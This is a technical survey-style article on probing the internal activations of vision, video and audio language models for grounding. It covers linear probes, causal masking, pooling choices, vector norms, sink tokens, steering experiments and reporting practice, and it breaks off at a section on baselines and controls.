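# Probing Representations for Cross-Modal Grounding in Vision, Video and Audio Models

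## What is probed, and what grounding means

Probing is used to find out what information a neural network holds internally. Researchers run a trained network on many inputs, record the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, and train a second, much smaller model to predict a known fact about each input from those numbers. If the small model does well on inputs outside its training set, the recorded numbers contain information about that fact. The method began with text and still images and is now also applied to models that take in pictures, video and sound and answer in words. There, it helps to check whether a model's description of a scene is based on its visual and audio input.

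*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar et al., 2026) illustrates a common failure in current audio-visual models with a video of a blue car and a woman walking a dog. The car and the dog are silent, and the only sound is an ambulance siren out of view. When a user asks the model to describe what it sees and hears, it reports a car engine and a barking dog but omits the siren. The siren may never have reached the model's internal states, or it may have been encoded there while the later computation that picks the words relied on the picture instead. The caption is the same in both cases, so collecting more captions can't show which one occurred. The first problem would require better audio encoding, and the second would require better use of the audio information already encoded. In the models whose internals they examined, Selvakumar and colleagues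 found mostly the second problem.

### The models

An encoder is a network that turns pixels, sound or text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. One common design, best known from OpenAI's CLIP, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Training on a large set of captioned images adjusts both encoders until an image and its caption get nearby vectors in a shared space. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that an image and a phrase get nearby vectors because they tend to occur together in the training data. A model of this design only scores how well an image and a sentence match; it doesn't generate text.

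Most vision-language models have three parts, which *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes as a visual encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into small squares, for instance 14 by 14 pixels, and produces a vector for each. The connector, often a linear map, projects those vectors into the language model's word-embedding space, and the language model then processes them like word vectors. For sound, an audio encoder similarly divides up a spectrogram, which plots how loud each frequency is at each moment, and a second connector passes the encoder's output to the language model. An omnimodal model has both sets of components and processes video, audio and text as one sequence. The vision encoder is usually a CLIP-type model, already trained on images with captions, so a probe that detects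 "dog" deep inside the language model may be detecting information that the encoder supplied.

Some models have no separate image encoder. They pass raw image patches through a single linear map, or convert the image into codes from a fixed list and treat the codes as extra vocabulary. The same layers then process both images and text, so there is no clear boundary at which to compare the two. Video-only encoders, by contrast, train without captions, by predicting hidden parts of a clip. They cannot describe what they represent in words, so researchers have to rely on outside measurements such as probes. Because the training includes no captions, whatever the probes find cannot have come from language.

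Nearly all these networks are transformers, and three terms describe what goes on in them. A token is one position in the input sequence: a piece of a word, an image patch, a short stretch of sound. A layer is one round of processing, and a model stacks dozens of them. An activation is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer updates it by addition:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

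Here h(i, l) is the activation of token i at layer l, a is the information attention brings in from other tokens, and f is the output a small feed-forward network adds by working on that token alone. In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. So if the image comes before the question, the image tokens cannot contain any information about the question for a probe to find.

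Reading activations requires access to the model's weights, which commercial services rarely provide. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that extracts activations from any layer of 16 open vision-language models and their variants.

### The linear probe

The standard instrument is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property it has this form:

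P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To look for the siren, a researcher collects clips with and without one, runs them through the model, and takes the activations at some layer. Each clip yields many audio tokens, so the researcher pools their activations into a single vector h, for example by averaging. The label y is 1 if the clip has a siren. Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and offset b, while the model stays frozen. The weights w define a direction in activation space. The probe measures how far h lies along that direction, adds b, and converts the result to a probability. The boundary between "siren" and "no siren" is the flat surface where w·h + b = 0.

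With more than two classes, a softmax over several such scores replaces the sigmoid. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced this version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They note that fitting it is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. They also compare probes to thermometers, placed at many points in a network at once without disturbing it. The comparison is slightly too favourable because a probe, unlike a thermometer, is trained on the labels it is meant to report, and one with thousands of weights can memorise them. Careful researchers therefore also train the probe on random labels as a control task.

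### Present, decodable, used

If the siren probe scores 95 per cent, saying that the model "knows" about the siren conflates claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that activations differ in some systematic way, however tangled, between clips with a siren and clips without. This claim is easy to satisfy. By the data processing inequality, if a network computes Z from Y, and Y from X, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. The raw audio file therefore contains at least as much information about the siren as any layer of the model. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion, shown both as a picture and as hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the picture.

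Linear decodability is a stronger claim, since it requires the information to be in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a fixed model, location, property and dataset, and requires that some W and b exist for which the average error of Wh + b stays within a stated tolerance. The result may change if any of those four changes. The survey's best example is a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes trained on the same network to distinguish "my" pieces from "yours" reached 99 per cent. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that information is missing. The researcher may have picked the wrong labels, or the information may have a shape that no flat boundary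 can separate, as in recurrent networks that the survey describes as arranging token position in concentric shells.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, and an ordinary probe provides no evidence for this. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that the probe and the model are trained separately, and that the probe's training does not take the model's original task into account. It cites an experiment in which a property had the same value in every example of the models' training data, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the resulting models, which shows that a probe can decode information the model does not use.

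To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations during a run (h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α its strength) to see whether behaviour changes. Attention knockout stops some tokens from attending to others at chosen layers, to see what information travelled by that route. In the siren case, one could steer along the probe's direction w and check whether the word "siren" appears in the caption, or stop the caption's tokens from attending to the video tokens and check whether the barking disappears. However, a large α may produce activations that never occur in normal runs, and the result then shows what the direction can do, which may not be what it normally does.

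### A working definition of grounding

In a probing study, a state inside a model counts as grounded if it depends on what the model saw or heard and corresponds to the concept the model expresses in words. To test dependence, researchers can keep the picture, swap the soundtrack, and check whether the state changes. To test correspondence, they can check whether the state goes with the same concept elsewhere. For example, a direction that separates siren clips from other clips might also separate sentences about sirens from other sentences. If a model reports barking only because it sees a dog, the state behind that report fails the dependence test, since it would not change with the soundtrack. A state that encodes a siren in the audio passes the dependence test, but if the model never mentions the siren, correspondence still has to be shown.

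Philosophers have proposed similar criteria for representation in general. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, which require that activations carry information about a property and that the system use this information in its task. Harding also requires that a state be able to misrepresent, since errors need explaining as much as successes do. The 2025 paper rejects this last condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support good performance in a narrow domain. There is a case for keeping it for multimodal models, because it would be useful to trace errors to internal states, such as when a caption describes a dog barking but the input contains no barking.

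The definition leaves out several things that other people call grounding. In computer vision, the word usually means locating something. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit use it for the ability to pick out the region of an image that matches a description, for example by drawing a box around a dog. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses, including the common ground that two speakers establish in conversation and the link between a statement and a database. The probing definition comes closest to what they call sensorimotor grounding, which ties a verbal representation to a perceptual one within the same system. They object that this kind of grounding anchors one representation in another without explaining how either connects to the world.

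The working definition takes no side in the old dispute over whether a model's words can refer to anything. Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols are like a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary for someone who knows no Chinese, and Bender and Koller made a similar case against text-only language models in 2020. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) goes further, arguing that a speaker's intention decides whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment, and that language models have no such intentions. A camera would not obviously supply them. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues instead that the training text's history of use by people in contact with the world may be enough, much as people today can refer to Napoleon without having met him. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee,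 2026) takes a middle position, allowing models a derivative kind of reference that language passes on to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

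### From layer probes to omnimodal models

Belinkov traces probing to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors. A year later, Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image classifiers, putting a probe at every stage. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error on held-out photographs fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block, rarely rising from one stage to the next. They also found that in a small, untrained digit-recognition network, the random layers alone cut a probe's error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent, so a good probe score need not reflect anything the network has learned.

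Around 2020, researchers began to study whether image-text transformers, which process a caption and an image together, combine information from the two. In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) removed all or part of one modality's input and measured how well the model still predicted the other. Pezzelle, Takmaz and Fernández (2021) compared the models' word vectors with human intuitions about meaning in *Word Representation Learning in Multimodal Pre-Trained Transformers*. In *Are Vision-Language Transformers Learning Multimodal Representations?*, Salin, Farah and colleagues (2022) designed probing datasets that made guessing from one modality harder. The models they tested combined image and text for colour but seemed to rely on regularities in the text for position and size, and further training on multimodal tasks did not reliably help.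 A correct answer about size may therefore not show grounding, because a model can guess an elephant's size from the word "elephant" without using the image.

These studies used existing models, which differ in data, size and design all at once. In *Grounded and Well-rounded*, Mickus, Zosa and Paperno (2023) instead trained hundreds of their own. Every model had the same decoder of about 64 million parameters and was trained to write English captions for a set of videos. The models differed in their input, which was another English caption, a Chinese caption, the video, or some combination of these. The team then selected groups of 40 models with matching accuracy, so that differences in accuracy could not explain differences in behaviour.

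Mickus and colleagues wanted to separate weak grounding, where extra input only teaches a model to map another source into a common space, from strong grounding, where it changes how the model handles language itself. They measured how often two models predict the same next word. Among models with a single kind of input, a pair with the same kind agreed more than a mixed pair 88 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no difference. This is expected, since the inputs differ. For models trained on several kinds of input but tested on English text alone, the figure was 52 per cent. The researchers read this as evidence for strong grounding. The effect is statistically significant but tiny, and each model appears in many of the pairs, so the test overstates the strength of the evidence. Some models that received a caption and a video together ignored the video entirely, which is evidence against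 strong grounding.

From about 2022, the models under study changed as developers began feeding image patches into an existing language model through a connector, a design that largely replaced purpose-built image-text transformers. Systems such as Video-LLaMA and Qwen2.5-Omni added audio encoders to this design. These models write free-form descriptions, so researchers can compare a model's description of a clip with what a probe reads from its activations. Sheta and colleagues call this a contrast between performance and competence. However, researchers have less experimental control over these models. Mickus and colleagues concede that training hundreds of matched models is not realistic at this scale, and most later studies have had to use whatever models developers release.

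## Capturing and pooling activations from images, video, audio and text

Researchers who probe a released model cannot change its training, but they choose which activations to record and how to combine them, and those choices affect what a probe can find. Suppose a model receives a short clip as 8 video frames of 256 tokens each and 250 audio tokens, along with a question of 20 text tokens. At every layer it then holds 2,318 vectors, while a standard linear probe takes only one. Each step in getting from these vectors to a single one can remove information or mix it with other information.

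### Where to read

A researcher can record activations inside the encoder, at the encoder's output, after the connector, or at a layer of the language model. Comparing probe results at these points helps locate a failure. If a linear probe detects a siren at the encoder's output but not after the connector, the connector has probably lost the information or put it into a form that a linear probe cannot read.

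A probe after the connector may score higher than one before it simply because it has more weights to fit. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied vision-language model, each image vector has 1,024 numbers before the connector and 4,096 after it. The language model also does not always receive the output of the encoder's last block. LLaVA-1.5 takes its image vectors from the second-to-last block, so a probe on the last block tests a state that the language model never receives. Encoder-free models, which exist for sound as well as images, have no separate encoder states to probe.

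Layer numbering is a common source of error. Some libraries return the input embeddings as entry 0 and the output of the first block as entry 1, while others number the first block as layer 0. The last entry may also include a final normalisation that the earlier entries lack.

Models differ in depth too, so layer 14 can be the middle of one model and the first third of another. Researchers usually account for this with relative depth, r = l / L, where l is the layer and L is the number of layers in the language model. Sheta and colleagues, for instance, probe each model at layer L/2, rounded up, and at layer L. But layers at the same relative depth may still be at different stages of processing. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three text-only models, after choosing a layer for each model from three candidates. The best candidate was the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B,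 a layer about two-thirds of the way through Gemma-2-9B, and one about halfway through Mistral-7B. Reading all three at the midpoint would have put Llama at a disadvantage. Probing every layer avoids the problem but requires more storage.

Image and text tokens in the same layer may be at different stages of processing. An image vector has passed through a whole encoder before it reaches the language model's first layer, where a text token is still a plain word embedding. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that informative image vectors entering the language model are closer in length to the vectors in its middle layers than to its word embeddings.

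### Finding each modality's tokens

The input to a multimodal model contains placeholder tokens that mark where the image or audio vectors will go. The software usually repeats the placeholder once per vector, so a researcher can find the image tokens by searching for the placeholder's ID. In some versions, though, the input contains a single placeholder that the model expands internally. An image with 256 vectors then shifts every later position by 255, so a span computed from the input text will point at the wrong activations.

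Chat formatting adds tokens that belong to no particular modality: markers before and after an image, row-end markers in some models, system instructions, and padding that makes the inputs in a batch equally long. A marker that follows an image can attend to all of the image's tokens and may hold a summary of them. Researchers have to decide whether to count formatting tokens as image, text or neither. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning et al., 2026) counts as text every position that is neither an image placeholder nor padding, so its text average includes the other formatting tokens.

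Some models interleave audio and video tokens. Qwen2.5-Omni divides a clip into two-second chunks and puts each chunk's visual tokens before its audio tokens. A researcher who takes everything from the first audio token to the last will therefore include most of the video tokens.

The number of tokens per image depends on preprocessing. An image of 448 by 448 pixels contains 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, which leaves 256 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. For video it also merges frames in pairs, so its smallest unit of time is two frames. To find the tokens for an object, a researcher has to use the grid that remains after merging. If the grid has H rows and W columns, the model lists tokens row by row, and the visual span starts at position s, then the token in row r and column c of frame f is at position

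s + fHW + rW + c

with every count starting at zero.

Qwen2.5-VL also accepts images at varying resolutions, and doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of tokens. If the images in one class tend to be larger, the token count helps predict the class. Agarwal guards against the same problem in text by keeping matched passages within 25 tokens of each other in length.

### What each token can contain

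In a causal language model, attention adds a mask M to its scores before it turns them into weights. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, write the mask out for a sequence of visual tokens followed by text:

M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

A score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so token i receives nothing from any later token j. Adding layers does not get round this. At layer 1, token i combines inputs from positions 1 to i. At layer 2 it combines the layer-1 states of the same positions, and none of those contains anything from a position after i. The same argument applies at every further layer. If the example clip enters as video, then audio, then the question, each group of tokens has the following limits:

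| Tokens | Positions | Input they can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 1 to 256 | Frame 1 |
| Frame 5 | 1,025 to 1,280 | Frames 1 to 5 |
| Frame 8 | 1,793 to 2,048 | All frames |
| Audio | 2,049 to 2,298 | All frames, and the sound so far |
| Question | 2,299 to 2,318 | All frames, all sound, and the question so far |

If the question is "What colour is the car on the left?", a probe on the visual tokens may decode the colours of all the cars in view, but it cannot identify which car the user asked about. Its failure would not indicate whether the model can answer.

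The mask also affects averages over a video. If a traffic light turns red only in frame 8, at most 256 of the 2,048 visual tokens can encode that change, whereas all of them can encode something visible in frame 1. A probe on the mean of all visual tokens may therefore detect early events better than late ones, even if the model represents both equally well by the time it answers. Researchers can avoid this by reading tokens from the same frame in every clip, or from a position after the whole clip.

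In Agarwal's text results, probes on the first token of a passage scored 0.50, which is chance on the scale used, because that token is always the same start marker and has nothing earlier to attend to.

Later parts of an input can still affect earlier tokens before they reach the language model. Image encoders usually let every patch attend to every other, so a token for the top left of a picture may already contain information about the bottom right. Video encoders that process several frames together and audio encoders that process a whole clip can also put information about later events into early tokens. Some language models relax the causal mask as well. In Gemma 3, the tokens of one image can attend to each other in both directions, and in PaliGemma they can also attend to the prompt. In any model, visual tokens can depend on a question that comes before the image. Running the same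 image with two different questions and comparing the visual states shows whether the question affects them. In a causal model with the question last, the states should match apart from rounding error.

Pei and colleagues tested what happens when visual tokens in already trained models, such as LLaVA, can attend to later positions. Most gains were small. Letting visual tokens attend to later visual tokens raised the score for describing relations between images from 16.6 to 18.1. Letting them attend to later text raised scores on two tests of reading text in images, from 22.5 to 23.0 on one and from 32.0 to 38.5 on the other. Removing the causal mask between text tokens badly disrupted the models' predictions. So on at least one task, the models can use information that the causal mask normally keeps out of the visual states.

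### From many tokens to one vector

A pooling rule combines the activations h(1), …, h(n) of n chosen tokens at a chosen layer into a vector z.

| Pooling | Formula | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | z = (1/n) Σ h(i) | Order and location; brief or small things shrink in proportion to their share of tokens |
| Last token | z = h(n) | Whatever attention has not moved to the final position |
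| Region | z = mean of h(i) for i in region R | Everything outside R, except what the encoder or attention has already mixed in |
| Per frame | z(f) = mean of h(i) for i in frame f | Layout within each frame; the order of frames survives |
| Max | z(k) = largest value of feature k over all tokens | Which token supplied which feature, and all values below the largest |
| Attention | z = Σ w(i) h(i), with w(i) = exp(q·h(i)/√d) / Σ exp(q·h(j)/√d) | Tokens with low weights, and order unless the activations encode it |

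In chat models, the last token of the prompt is usually a marker that opens the model's turn. This token is the same for every input, so its activations can differ between inputs only through attention. The model predicts its first word from this position, so it is a natural place to probe for the upcoming answer but a poor place to probe for details the answer does not need. Region pooling requires boxes or masks for the objects in an image. Per-frame pooling produces several vectors, which the researcher must either concatenate or pass to a probe that handles sequences.

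In attention pooling, the researcher trains a query q along with the classifier. The query is a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the activations. A token whose activation points in a similar direction to q gets a high weight. *ReLope* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single query for all image and text tokens and starts it near zero. This makes the initial weights almost equal, so the probe starts close to a mean and moves away from it only as training gives some tokens more weight.

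A single query yields one set of weights, which is a limitation if the evidence lies in several places. *Efficient probing*, a method from *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), uses several queries at once. Each query u(m) has its own weights a(m), and the probe joins the resulting summaries end to end:

a(m) = softmax(Xᵀu(m)), y(m) = W(m) X a(m)

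Here X is the matrix of token activations and W(m) projects the m-th summary to a smaller vector. Earlier attentive probes also multiplied X by a key matrix K before comparing the result with a query q. That matrix is unnecessary, since (KX)ᵀq equals Xᵀ(Kᵀq), and training can find the vector Kᵀq directly. With 12 queries, an earlier attentive probe with 1.95 million trained parameters and the efficient one with 1.36 million both reached 75.1 per cent on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. For video, attentive probes often weight tokens across time as well as space.

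Pooling across modalities raises a further problem, because the modalities supply such different numbers of tokens. In the example clip, a plain mean over all 2,318 tokens works out as

z = 0.883 × video mean + 0.108 × audio mean + 0.009 × text mean

so video makes up 88 per cent of the average, audio 11 per cent and text less than 1 per cent. These shares depend on preprocessing and not on how much each modality matters. Sampling 16 frames from the same clip would raise the share of video to 94 per cent. A researcher can instead average each modality separately and then take the mean of the three averages. Each modality now has a weight of one-third, and a single text token counts about 100 times as much as a single video token. Neither weighting is right in general, and both hide which modality a signal came from. Joining the three averages end to end keeps them apart, but triples the number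 of weights in the probe.

Sheta and colleagues take the unweighted mean of activations over all input tokens. They ask about images of simple shapes, and the answer depends on which object the question picks out, so only tokens after the image can encode it. An image takes up 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, so the question tokens contribute only a few per cent of the average. The probes on LLaVA-1.5 barely beat probes trained on shuffled labels, which the team interprets as a sign of weaker competence. The small share of question tokens in the average may be part of the reason, although probes on Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o were almost perfectly accurate on many question types with the same kind of pooling.

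Jiang and colleagues showed vision-language models an image while asking how concrete a word is. They averaged text and image activations separately, then trained probes to predict human ratings from the text average, the image average, and the mean of the two. In Qwen2.5-VL, the text average worked best, the image average worked poorly, and the mean of the two fell in between. Masking partly explains this. If the image comes before the prompt, as in the usual chat format, the image tokens cannot contain information about the word the model has to rate, so a probe on the image average can use only what the picture reveals about that word.

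### Vector length and sink tokens

If modalities have vectors of different lengths, an equally weighted average favors those with longer vectors. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the average length of word embeddings and of image vectors after the connector in four models. Image vectors averaged 56.9 and word embeddings 0.86 in Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 40.0 and 1.1 in LLaVA-1.5. In KimiVL and GLM-4.1V, image vectors were between five and six times as long as word embeddings. An equally weighted average taken at the language model's input can therefore consist almost entirely of the image.

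The difference comes largely from a design that most current transformers share, in which a layer normalises its input but not its output:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(Norm(h(l)))

Here F is the layer's attention or feed-forward step. Each layer adds to h without rescaling the sum, so vectors tend to grow with depth. Image vectors have already grown through a deep encoder, whereas word embeddings have not passed through any layers.

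Length also affects how fast a state changes. Li and colleagues assume that a layer adds an update of length C at an angle φ to the current state, and derive the angle θ by which the state turns:

tan θ = C sin φ / (|h| + C cos φ)

An update of length 1 at a right angle to the state turns a text state of length 1 by 45 degrees, but an image state of length 40 by only 1.4 degrees. Real updates are less uniform, but the team found that image states change direction more slowly from layer to layer than text states in the models they measured. A probe on image tokens in the early layers may therefore read little more than the connector's output. If its accuracy stays flat across those layers, that is weak evidence that the language model is actively preserving the information.

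Some tokens have extreme values of their own. In LLaVA-1.5 the standard deviation of image vector lengths was 45.6, larger than the mean of 40.0, which suggests a few very long vectors among many short ones. One source of such values is attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention or have extreme activations while carrying little about the particular input. Fan and colleagues identify sinks in the CLIP encoder by a final-layer length above 75. For sinks in the language model they use a ratio,

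φ(x) = max |x(k)| / √(mean of x²)

where k runs over a few features known to become very large in sinks, and they count a token as a sink if the ratio exceeds 20. In models based on LLaMA-2 7B, the features are numbers 1,415 and 2,533.

The average encoder sink was nearly the same vector across 1,000 images, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Fan and colleagues also describe "dead" tokens, which are similar across images too but receive little attention. Sinks and dead tokens together make up about 40 per cent of visual tokens. Removing the sinks from LLaVA-1.5 changed its average benchmark score only from 52.7 to 52.8. Earlier researchers had interpreted the long CLIP vectors as stores of information about the whole image. That view is hard to reconcile with sinks that barely differ between images, at least for this encoder.

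Sink tokens mainly harm a probe trained on mean-pooled activations when their number varies from image to image. Sinks have large norms, so one more or one fewer can shift the mean by more than the object the researcher is looking for. A fixed group of identical sinks would do little harm, because it would add the same constant to every image's mean, which the probe's bias term can absorb.

Which tokens look extreme depends on the quantity recorded. *OScaR* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the queries, keys and values that attention computes from the activations. In text models, these vectors were unusually short for sink tokens. In multimodal models, they also differed between modalities and included some very long outliers. A threshold chosen for hidden states will not carry over to keys or values.

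Researchers normalise activations in several ways to handle these differences. Dividing each vector by its length keeps only its direction. RMSNorm, which many language models use internally, divides by the root mean square of the features and then multiplies each feature by a learned gain. Applying the model's own normalisation gives the probe roughly the same input as the next layer. Standardising subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples. Whitening also removes correlations between features, and researchers sometimes apply it before transferring a probe between modalities. Min-max scaling, which Jiang and colleagues use, maps each feature to a fixed range, so a single extreme value can squeeze that feature's other values into a small part of the range.

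If two token vectors have lengths 100 and 1, averaging them and then normalising the result gives almost exactly the direction of the longer one. Normalising each vector before averaging weights them equally. Standardising each modality separately removes the difference between the modalities' means, which helps if that difference is irrelevant to the study but would undermine a study of the modality gap.

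### Studies in which pooling changed the result

The clearest evidence comes from image classification. *Attention, Please!* compares linear probes with efficient probing on frozen image models, and the gain depends on how developers trained the model:

| Model | Linear probe | Efficient probing |
|---|---|---|
| DiT (image generation) | 32.7% | 57.0% |
| SimMIM (filling in hidden patches) | 51.5% | 65.1% |
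| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| CLIP (matching images and captions) | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| DINOv2, base size (self-supervised, partly on whole images) | 83.2% | 84.0% |

CLIP and DINOv2 learn a summary vector for the whole image, so a linear probe on that vector works well. MAE and SimMIM learn to reconstruct missing patches and spread their information over many tokens. The ranking of models therefore depends on the probing method. MAE is well behind BYOL, a model trained on whole-image summaries, with linear probes (67.7 against 74.3 per cent) but slightly ahead with efficient probing (75.6 against 75.1 per cent).

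The probe's greater flexibility explains only part of the gain. On MAE, a uniform average gives 66.7 per cent. Replacing it with a single learned query adds only 768 parameters and gives about 71.7. Adding a learned projection to the uniform average takes far more parameters but gives only 68.0. Most of the improvement from the single query must therefore come from choosing the right tokens. The queries that contributed most to accuracy also put more of their weight inside the box around the labelled object.

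Pooling can also create an apparent difference between modalities. Zeng and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Qwen2.5-VL would answer a question correctly. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, multiplied by 100. With a last-token probe, the AUC was 81.94 when the model saw an image and 85.25 when it read a caption instead. Attention pooling reduced the gap from 3.31 points to 1.25, so the choice of reading position accounted for more than half of the apparent difference in how much the model's internal states reveal about its errors. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the image for a caption also changes which answers are right, which weakens the comparison.

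Studies of retrieval (finding the image or text that matches a query) seem to disagree about whether the mean or the last token works better. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) reports that the mean consistently beat the last token, the maximum and the minimum when general-purpose multimodal models did retrieval without further training. *M3DR* (2025) reports that the last token beat the mean, 49.3 to 35.9, in document retrieval models built on Gemma 3. Training probably explains the difference. A model trained for retrieval through its last token can learn to collect a summary there, whereas an ordinary chat model has to use that position to predict the next word.

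In Agarwal's text experiments, the average scores differed little: 0.764 for the last token, 0.770 for the mean and 0.780 for the best pooling rule, which combines windows of tokens. These averages include many concepts that nearly every rule detected easily or not at all. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The last token's score also varied more between models than the mean's. Nearly all the passages were 300 to 500 tokens long and none contained images, so the figures are only a rough guide to sequences in which one modality supplies thousands of tokens.

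A researcher should use the same pooling to fit a direction and to score with it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) scored every token of a text with directions fitted at the last token, then kept the maximum score. In every case, this did worse than scoring only the last token. The other tokens may still have contained the information, since the study did not fit any directions on them.

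The largest effect appears when researchers use a probe's direction to change what a model does. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for directions that represent colours in the image vectors of three models. In one method they trained an attentive probe in which a single vector u both weights the tokens and scores the colour. In the other they averaged the tokens that showed a colour and subtracted the average over all tokens:

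v(c) = μ(c) − μ(all), rescaled to length 1

They then replaced one colour's direction with another's in the image vectors of 60 photographs and asked the model what colour the object was. If v(A) is the original colour's direction and v(B) the new one's, each token changes as follows:

h′ = h − (h·v(A)) v(A) + (h·v(A)) v(B)

With the probe's directions, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 output the new colour in 3.7 per cent of trials, and InternVL2.5 did so in 61.1 per cent. With the averaged directions, the rates were 84.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, 95.7 per cent for Gemma 3 and 88.4 per cent for InternVL2.5.

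A classifier needs only a direction that separates the classes. If two classes have means μ(1) and μ(0) and the same normally distributed spread, with covariance matrix Σ, the best separating direction is Σ⁻¹(μ(1) − μ(0)). This can point well away from μ(1) − μ(0), the change that takes an average member of one class to the other. When Savietto and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation among the probe vectors, success rose to 32.2 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL, 16.3 in Gemma 3 and 92.0 in InternVL2.5, so directions irrelevant to the model's behaviour were part of the problem. Besides pooling, the two methods also differed in their images, as the team trained the probes on scenes with several objects and computed the averages from images with one.

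Agarwal found a similar split in text. Two pooling rules, one weighting tokens by attention and the other by the accuracy of individual attention heads, ranked near the top for detecting concepts but had almost no effect when used for steering. Plain averages were more consistent across the two tests.

### Tools, storage and access

To record activations, a researcher attaches a hook, a small function that receives a layer's input and output each time the layer runs. VLM-Lens, a toolkit from Sheta and colleagues, handles this for the vision-language models it supports. The user specifies the model, prompt, image folder and layers in a settings file, and the toolkit can print the available layer names. It then runs the model, saves each chosen layer's output to a database, and removes the hooks so that they do not affect later runs. Each database entry contains the model's name and architecture,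 the image path, the prompt, the label, the layer, and the activations with their dimensions. The entry does not record which positions hold image tokens, so anyone who wants to pool by modality has to save those positions separately. For other models, including audio models, *TDHook* (2025) describes a more general library that works with any model written in PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks.

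Saving every token takes a lot of space. Qwen2.5-VL's 7-billion-parameter version has 28 layers, each producing 3,584 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the example clip takes up 16.6 megabytes per layer and 465 megabytes across all layers, so 10,000 such clips would need about 4.7 terabytes. Saving only three modality averages per layer reduces this to 6 gigabytes, but researchers can't later recover a region, a frame or an attention-weighted sum from an average. A reasonable compromise is to save averages at every layer and all tokens at two or three layers.

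Because researchers need a model's weights and enough memory to run it, the language models in these studies mostly have 12 billion parameters or fewer. Open weights also let others repeat the measurement, but only if the paper describes it fully. Jiang and colleagues provide a good example. Their appendix gives the checkpoints, the prompts, the rule for each average, the scaling and the random seed. For a study with video and sound, a paper should report:

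- the exact model version, its numerical precision, any compression of the weights, and the versions of the main software libraries;
- the image resolution, the number of frames and how they were sampled, and the length and sampling rate of the audio;
- the full prompt with its chat formatting, including whether the question comes before or after the media;
- whether image tokens attend causally or in both directions, in the encoder as well as the language model;
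- the name of the layer that supplied the activations, how the authors count layers, the total number of layers, and whether they read before or after normalisation;
- how the authors located each modality's tokens, how many there were, and where they counted markers, system instructions and padding;
- the pooling formula, including the weight of each modality and the number of trained parameters in any learned pooling;
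- the scaling method, the data used to fit it, and whether it came before or after pooling;
- any threshold for removing sink tokens, with results for the same probe when they stay in.

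## Baselines and controls for a multimodal probe

A probe score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, which depends on the data. If 85 per cent of the clips in a test set contain no siren, a classifier that always answers "no siren" scores 85, and a probe at 87.8 barely improves on it. Researchers also compare the probe with an upper reference, such as the score of human listeners or of a sound classifier trained directly on the recordings. If that classifier scores 89 on the same clips, the probe is close to that upper reference.

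A probe that clearly beats the majority class may still not show that the model represents sirens. The probe may have memorised the recordings, or a probe on an untrained network might have done as well. The label may also have leaked in through the question, the picture or the scene. Each of these explanations needs its own control.

### What the probe can learn by itself

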